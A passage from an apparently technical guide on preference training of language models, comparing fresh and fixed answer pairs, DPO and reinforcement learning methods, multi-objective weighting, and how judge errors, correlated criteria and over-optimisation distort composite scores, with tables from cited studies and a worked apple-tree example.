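But optimising the score with reinforcement learning did not always produce a higher score. For the 70B model, RLOO scored slightly lower than DPO on fixed pairs, and several RLOO runs crashed. Each 70B result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

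Sun and colleagues plot KL only for the two methods that use fresh answers. Reward rose faster and KL rose more slowly with soft labels than with RLOO. Because there are no KL figures for the fixed-answer runs, the results don't rule out that part of the advantage of fresh answers comes from moving further from the reference policy. They also chose β by reward alone. For soft labels on fresh answers at 70B, the settings they searched correspond to a KL coefficient between 0.0001 and 0.001 in the intended objective, which is a very weak penalty. The experiment shows which methods raise the judge's score most, but not which come closest to the intended trade-off between score and KL.

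Training in rounds nearly matched fresh answers. These are the 70B model's results with soft labels:

| Round | Reward, answers resampled each round | Reward, fresh answers throughout | Win rate, resampled each round | Win rate, fresh throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.753 | 5.916 | 75.9% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 5.875 | 5.986 | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 5.981 | 6.056 | 90.3% | 90.1% |

Three rounds of resampling beat one round with fresh answers. Later rounds also added new prompts and updated the reference policy, so some of the gain would be expected even without fresher answers. A developer can generate each round's answers in bulk, which is more efficient than generating them during training.

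Fresh answers lost their advantage when the judge was unavailable during training. When a reward model trained on the pairs replaced the judge, the 8B model's win rate was 57.3 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for DPO on fixed pairs. A developer with a composite score can avoid this problem by running the original judge on every new answer.

### When a model's own answers make worse pairs

A model that writes few good answers may learn more from another model's answers than from its own. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds with DPO. In each round they used either on-policy pairs or *UltraFeedback* answers from other models. The same small model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

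| Pairs in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B, before preference training | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models', then other models' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then other models' | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

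On-policy pairs were better for Llama in every case. For Zephyr, the other models' answers were better at first, but its own answers were much better once it had trained on them. Phi-2 seemed to do better with the other models' answers throughout, but its scores hardly moved. With 805 test prompts, differences of about one point at such low win rates could easily be due to chance.

The team explains the pattern with two stages. A model first needs diverse answers to learn what the judge prefers, then high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. They also propose a test for which stage a model is in, based on whether its own answers or the existing ones are closer to what the judge favours.

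A simpler explanation fits the Zephyr results equally well. From two poor answers, a model can learn which is less poor, but it doesn't see a good answer. If the apple-tree policy wrote only answers like D, fresh sampling would keep producing pairs of vague, mostly wrong answers, and the policy would learn more from pairs containing A, B and C.

On-policy pairs also need informative scores. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on visual questions, pairs built from checklist scores improved it, but pairs built from a coarser outcome check made it worse. Both kinds of pair came from the model's own answers, 32 per prompt, so the difference must come from the labels and selection rules.

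In a larger test on their own benchmark, Yu and colleagues split the training data into three parts and updated the reference policy after each. The resulting model scored 61.0, compared with 59.3 for a single stage, and most of the gain was in reasoning. They credit the updated reference policy, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of fresher answers.

They also tried pairs collected for a different family of models, but plain DPO converged slowly on them. The final loss was lowest when they first trained the model to imitate the chosen answers and used the result as the reference policy. This imitation step brings the model closer to the data when fresh sampling is impractical, but a lower loss on the training pairs doesn't guarantee better answers.

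### Fresh pairs against reinforcement learning

In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared DPO on fresh pairs with GRPO and other reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF, which has human labels, and on *UltraFeedback*. Methods that needed fresh answers used a trained reward model as the judge. GPT-5.2 then compared each trained model with its starting model.

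| Method (Qwen2.5-7B, November 2026) | Win rate after HH-RLHF | Length-controlled win rate after *UltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 81.7% | 69.3% |
| IPO, fixed pairs | 84.5% | 72.4% |
| IPO, fresh pairs | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 70.6% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 73.3% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 77.9% |

DPO on fresh pairs matched GRPO on HH-RLHF but scored 4 points lower on UltraFeedback. IPO on fresh pairs did slightly better than GRPO on both datasets, so these results don't show a general advantage for reinforcement learning over training on pairs.

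A better test compares methods at the same distance from the reference policy. He and colleagues varied the strength of each method's KL penalty and plotted reward against KL. The curves for the fresh-pair and reinforcement learning methods overlapped almost completely. This is the most direct evidence here that, once the answers are fresh, training on pairs and training on scores achieve similar trade-offs between reward and KL in practice. The fresh pairs had hard labels, so the two approaches still have different theoretical optima, but these runs stopped before the difference became visible.

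When DPO was trained on fixed pairs from HH-RLHF, its accuracy on held-out human comparisons kept improving, but its win rate peaked and then fell. So low loss on old pairs was a poor guide to the quality of new answers. At small KL, DPO still had a higher win rate than GRPO for the same KL, probably because the human labels were more reliable than the reward model. With a composite score, the same judge grades old and new answers, so fixed pairs wouldn't have that advantage.

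Ultra-DPO combines the DPO loss on fixed human-labelled pairs with a second term on fresh answers. It needs no judge, because it uses the policy's own implicit reward as the score. One coefficient, β₁, applies to the pairs and the implicit reward, and another, β₂, sets the KL penalty on fresh answers. With λ as the weight of the second term, that term adds an update of

λ · (β₁ − β₂) · ∇KL( π ‖ π₀ )

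where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. He and colleagues found that β₁ should be larger than β₂. The extra term then increases the KL divergence, whereas the intended objective penalises it. In effect, the method amplifies the preferences that the pairs have already taught. With β₂ close to zero, KL rose sharply and the win rate dropped.

Ultra-DPO's gains are large, and with half of the HH-RLHF labels it beat every other method trained on the full set. This makes it attractive when human labels are scarce. It is less relevant to a developer with a composite score, because they can grade fresh answers with the real judge instead of the policy's estimate.

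### One model for many weightings

Fresh pairs also make it possible to train one model for many sets of weights. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, introduced a method of this kind, MO-ODPO, developed mainly at Google DeepMind. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and write it at the start of the prompt.
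2. Sample two answers from the current model.
3. Score both on every criterion, without showing the weights to the reward models, and add up the scores using the weights drawn.
4. Take one DPO step with the higher-scoring answer as chosen.

After training, a user can request a different balance by changing the numbers in the prompt. In the apple-tree example, the preferred response in a fresh pair of A and C would be A when the prompt gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and C when the weight is 0.4. A would be preferred to D whatever the weights, so training on that pair would teach the model about quality but not how to use the weights.

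Gupta and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on dialogue, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarising Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and factual consistency. They measured average rewards at eleven weightings. MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs than either reinforcement learning with the same weights in the prompt or averaging the parameters of models that were each trained by reinforcement learning on one reward. Averaging models trained on one reward each with online DPO gave higher scores on each single reward but worse trade-offs at weightings between the extremes. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the answers, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than those of the other methods, with the smallest lead over reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt.

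The distribution of training weights made a large difference. On the dialogue task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not a mixture of the two. On summaries, drawing mostly near-equal weights produced a model that behaved almost the same at every setting. Hard labels could contribute to the problem on dialogue, because with the apple-tree answers, an ideal learner would switch abruptly from always giving C to always giving A as the helpfulness weight passed 0.5.

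In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, training only small adapters, but could not reproduce the wide range of trade-offs. The model hardly responded to the weights, and further passes over the data improved its rewards slightly without widening the range. They point out that if a model's answers differ mainly in overall quality, the same answer wins under every weighting, so the labels contain no information about the weights. They attribute the failure to their setting, since the original work trained all the parameters of a larger model, and for longer.

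Their own method, MAESTRO, uses PPO instead of pairs and repeatedly shifts the distribution of weightings used in training towards those with the lowest current scores. On BeaverTails, its lowest composite score across the balances of harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76, against 0.41 for the best competing method in that test. For humour and helpfulness, the figures were 1.08 and 0.67. Training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models.

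MAESTRO did not have the best worst-case score on summaries, where the two rewards conflict less. Its rule also has a weakness, because a low score can mean that a weighting is hard rather than that the model needs more practice on it. The best apple-tree answer scores 0.95 if only one criterion counts but 0.625 at equal weights. A rule that selects weightings with low scores would keep selecting equal weights even if the model already handled them perfectly.

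### Which gaps fresh sampling closes

Fresh sampling mainly fixes the problem of answers missing from the pairs. In the earlier five-word example, DPO raised the probability of "above above above above" to 0.24, but the fixed pair did not include that answer, so the data did not show the problem. If the developer drew two fresh answers at that point, there would be a 42 per cent chance of getting this text at least once. The judge would score it badly, and training would lower its probability again. Fresh sampling also limits the harm when probability moves from a chosen answer to something worse.

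Neither fresh pairs nor reinforcement learning is likely to find a perfect answer if the policy writes one only once in a million attempts. Answers from a stronger model can help, as they did with Zephyr.

Hard labels record which answer scored higher but not by how much. Fresh sampling does not restore that information, so the apple-tree policy still moves towards always giving A. It moves more slowly, however, because identical answers cannot form a useful pair, and once A's probability reaches 99 per cent, two draws differ only about 2 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning with the intended KL penalty would stop with A's probability at 58 per cent for β = 0.1. Training with soft labels on fresh pairs would stop there too, as long as the developer keeps the original reference policy.

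## What if the composite score is a poor measure of quality?

Training may fail to raise the composite score, or it may raise the score without improving the answers because the score is a poor measure of quality. A developer can tell which happened by grading new answers twice, once with the original judge and once with people or a different judge. If the original judge's scores haven't risen, the problem is in the training, but if they have risen and the other grades haven't, the problem is in the score.

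Suppose the apple-tree judge gave A 0.95 for helpfulness because of A's confident tone, but the correct score is 0.70. A's true composite is then 0.54, lower than both B's and C's. Soft labels, fresh pairs and reinforcement learning don't correct this error, because they all rely on the judge's score. A method that optimises the judged composite more faithfully will favour A more reliably.

### Picking the top answer also picks the judge's errors

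If all the answers to a prompt are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed, the top score goes to the answer with the largest error in its favour. On average, the judge overrates the top answer of 5 by about 1.16 standard deviations of its errors, and the top answer of 100 by about 2.5. It underrates the bottom answer by the same amount. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest and lowest scores among 100 equally good answers differ by 0.25 on average, enough for the pair to pass a filter that requires a margin of 0.20.

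Real answers do differ in quality. If quality and error are independent and both normal, the real share of the top answer's lead over the average is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the candidates' quality and the judge's errors have equal variance, half of the top candidate's lead in score reflects better quality. Sampling more candidates still helps, because that half grows with the lead. But the share that reflects quality can shrink during training. A policy that has learned to write consistently good answers produces candidates of similar quality, while the judge's errors may be as large as before.

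Larger samples do harm when the judge makes rare but large mistakes. Suppose that 1 per cent of the policy's answers are the worst it writes, but something in them makes the judge rank them first. The judge ranks everything else perfectly, so it gets 98 per cent of random pairs right. This is what happens when a developer keeps the judge's favourite:

| Answers sampled | Chance of keeping a bad answer | True win rate against one random answer |
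|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 79% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% |
| 20 | 18% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves a general version of this. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its bound on the loss from judge error grows with the number of samples N times the share of pairs that the judge gets wrong. Keeping the best of N can make any answer up to N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, including answers the judge overrates. But too few samples may not include a good answer, so N needs tuning. With the right N, best-of-N has a worst-case guarantee close to the best possible for any method of sampling and scoring.

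They also propose a milder rule, picking at random from the top N/M answers, where a larger M makes the rule more selective. In the example above, picking at random from the top 10 of 100 keeps a bad answer only 10 per cent of the time and wins about 86 per cent of comparisons. Picking from the top 100 of 1,000 would do about as well, so extra samples no longer hurt.

These results are about win rates, which count a disastrous answer as just one loss. The intended objective measures average reward, and Sriraman and Block show that a judge with a low pairwise error rate can still cause a large loss in it. They study how to pick an answer for a user, not how to build training pairs, but the same reasoning should apply to the chosen answer. It should also apply in reverse to the rejected answer, which may be a good one that the judge badly underrated. A developer who suspects rare, large errors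 has reason to sample fewer answers or to draw both members of the pair from a wider band. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that the extremes of several hundred samples make poor pairs, although judge error is only one possible cause.

### Do more criteria cancel out the errors?

Averaging k scores with independent errors of equal size divides the error variance by k. If any two of the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of the variance that remains is

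ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With four criteria and independent errors, the standard deviation halves. With ρ = 0.6, it falls only to 0.84 of its original size, and even an unlimited number of criteria would leave it at 0.77. Changing the weights doesn't remove an error that all the criteria share. If a confident tone adds 0.1 to both of A's scores, it adds 0.1 to the composite under any weights that sum to 1.

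One judge's scores on different criteria are often strongly correlated. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) used four language models to grade answers from the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most of the rank correlations between criteria were above 0.93. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 GPT-4o judgments and found that scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one underlying factor, while those for conciseness and safety did not.

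These are correlations between scores, not errors, and as with *Apertus 1.5*, some of the similarity is real because a stronger model tends to do better on every criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) comes closer to measuring the errors, using 12 language model judges and 2,377 student essays. It fits a statistical model of essay quality and judge harshness, then measures how strongly a judge's remaining errors correlate across criteria. Researchers who study human grading call this correlation the *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences every separate grade.

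Scores given in a single call did reflect such a shared impression. Averaging helps less when the criteria share even a modest error. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, for example, averaging four criteria would cut their standard deviation to 0.69 of the original, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent. The study's method may also miss some of the shared error, because the model estimates quality largely from the judges' own scores. If all 12 judges overrate long essays, the model would count length as quality.

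Grading each criterion in a separate call halved the halo in Sunkavalli's test, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main runs for the same reason. Repeating the same call is less useful because it averages out only the random part of the error, which makes a score more stable but not more accurate. There is no good evidence that the halo is worse in language models than in trained human graders.

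A judge's harshness matters less for building training pairs than for marking essays. Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but a constant difference cancels out when one judge grades every answer to a prompt. The difference still matters if the developer sets a minimum score or the judge changes partway through. One version upgrade shifted scores by 133 points, easily enough to determine which answer is preferred when each version graded one answer in the pair.

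Asking the judge for one overall verdict doesn't avoid these problems. In Feuer and colleagues' experiments, the five criterion scores left between 26 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) and 90 per cent (DeepSeek-R1-32B) of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained. The judges kept conciseness most distinct from the other criteria but gave it almost no weight in the verdict. Some of the unexplained variation may reflect sensible considerations outside the rubric. Still, a developer who wants conciseness to count should compute the composite with a formula.

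### How often do labels disagree with another judge?

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked the labels in five public preference datasets with a separate reward model, FsfairX. In four of the datasets, FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. One of the four was HelpSteer2, where the team had built the pairs from average scores. FsfairX agreed with the labels more often in the fifth dataset, which pairs working code with deliberately broken code.

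A disagreement of 20 to 30 per cent is not an error rate for the labels, because the reward model may be wrong instead. The reward model is also not fully independent, since its training data included *UltraFeedback*, one of the datasets it was used to check. *UltraFeedback* itself reported human agreement with its labels of only 59 to 68 per cent.

The team got better evidence by removing the disputed pairs and retraining. The table shows average scores over 14 benchmarks for versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Before DPO, the Llama version scored 50.1 and the Qwen version scored 56.6.

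| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, disputed pairs removed | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, disputed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| *UltraFeedback* | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

All ten averages rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points, although each model trained on fewer pairs. These small but consistent gains suggest that many of the disputed labels were wrong or at least unhelpful.

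Filtering for a large gap worked less well than filtering for agreement. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only pairs with reward gaps above the 60th percentile lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Keeping every pair on which the reward model agreed with the label raised it by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. The gap filter removed more than half of the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of large gaps.

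### Over-optimisation

If a score is only roughly right, raising it usually improves quality at first and then stops doing so. Researchers call the later stage *over-optimisation*. In the apple-tree example, with A's true composite at 0.54, the best policy for the judge's scores gives these averages:

| Policy | Average composite according to the judge | True average composite |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.558 | 0.520 |
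| β = 0.5 | 0.581 | 0.533 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.640 | 0.553 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.549 |
| Always A | 0.690 | 0.540 |

The judge's average keeps rising, but the true average peaks near β = 0.1. At first, training mainly moves probability away from D, which is bad by the true measure too. After that, it moves probability from B and C to A, which is worse than both. The judge's scores don't show this turning point, so the developer needs another measure of quality to find it.

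*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in a synthetic experiment. One reward model stood in for human judgment and labelled the data used to train a second, imperfect one. Optimising the second model's score too far lowered the first model's score, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported consistent over-optimisation in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained with DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, none of which uses a separate reward model.

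With DPO, some of the error comes from limited data rather than from the judge. Barla and colleagues point out that DPO treats its estimate of the reward as exact. It therefore favours an answer with a slightly higher estimated reward, even if that estimate is much less certain and another answer may be the safer choice. Their method, PEPO, relies only on preferences shared by several separately trained models, and it also worked well on a 34-billion-parameter model. But it cannot correct a bias that runs through all the labels. If the judge prefers a confident tone throughout the data, every model will learn that same preference.

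### The easiest criterion improves most

Even a judge that makes no errors can lead a policy to improve one criterion and neglect another. When β is large, the policy changes only slightly, and the average of any quality q changes by approximately

Cov(q, s) / β

where s is the composite score and the covariance is over the reference policy's own answers. A criterion therefore improves quickly if the policy's answers already vary a lot on it and the better ones score higher overall. Tone and length are easy to vary. Accuracy may hardly vary if the model doesn't know the facts, and then even a large weight has little to act on. The formula also applies to qualities outside the composite. If longer answers happen to score higher, length will rise although nobody made it a criterion.

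With the original apple-tree scores and weights, helpfulness has twice as large a covariance with the composite as accuracy does. At β = 0.5, average helpfulness rises from 0.59 to 0.62 and average accuracy from 0.51 to 0.52. At β = 0.1, helpfulness reaches 0.75 but accuracy falls below its starting value, to 0.47. At β = 0.05, helpfulness is 0.86 and accuracy is 0.38. The composite keeps rising as β falls. A developer who would not accept less accurate answers has chosen the wrong composite, and could find this out by tracking each criterion separately.

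The wordiness of *CantoneseLLM v2* and the overviews that early checklist-trained models wrote in place of answers are similar shortcuts in real models.

Selecting data by a single score can also favour some abilities over others. Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture of the five datasets using only the reward model's scores, and compared Llama trained on it with Llama trained on TuluDPO. The mixture led to a slightly higher score on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions (57.4 against 56.8), but much lower scores on competition mathematics (13.8 against 22.7) and programming (59.1 against 67.2). Llama's score on grade-school mathematics was 75.0, down from 76.2 before DPO. The filter probably changed the mix of tasks as well as the quality of the labels. Adding filters for prompt quality and task type brought the overall average to 56.0, two points above TuluDPO, with 30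 per cent fewer pairs.

### Who should judge the trained model?

The judge that built the pairs is a poor choice for grading the trained model, because it would count its own errors as improvement. In the apple-tree example, it would report a gain of 0.08 at β = 0.1 when the real gain was 0.03. For a policy that always gives A, it would report 0.13 when the real gain was 0.02. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes this argument about search systems, where developers use the same kind of judge to filter training data and to rank the finished systems. The evaluation stops being meaningful once the systems have learned to imitate the judge. MINT's results have this weakness, since the same judge selected the pairs and graded the replies.

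A different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Language models from different companies may all favour long or confident answers, and even switching to another type of judge may not avoid shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares language models with another kind of automatic grader, which its subtitle describes as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places".

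Human judges are therefore worth including in the final check, which needs far fewer human judgments than training does. With 400 blind comparisons between the trained model and its starting model, the standard error on the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 57 per cent win rate from an even split. At Lambert's prices, that would cost between $400 and a few thousand dollars. The comparisons should use new prompts, and in some of them judges should compare the responses on a single criterion, since an overall preference can hide a loss of accuracy.

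An outside judge loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to make choices. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model, measures each with its own 400 comparisons and keeps the winner. The winner's measured win rate will be about 4.7 percentage points too high on average, for the same reason that a judge overrates the best of 20 answers. The developer can remove that bias by picking the winner first and then running fresh comparisons on it alone.
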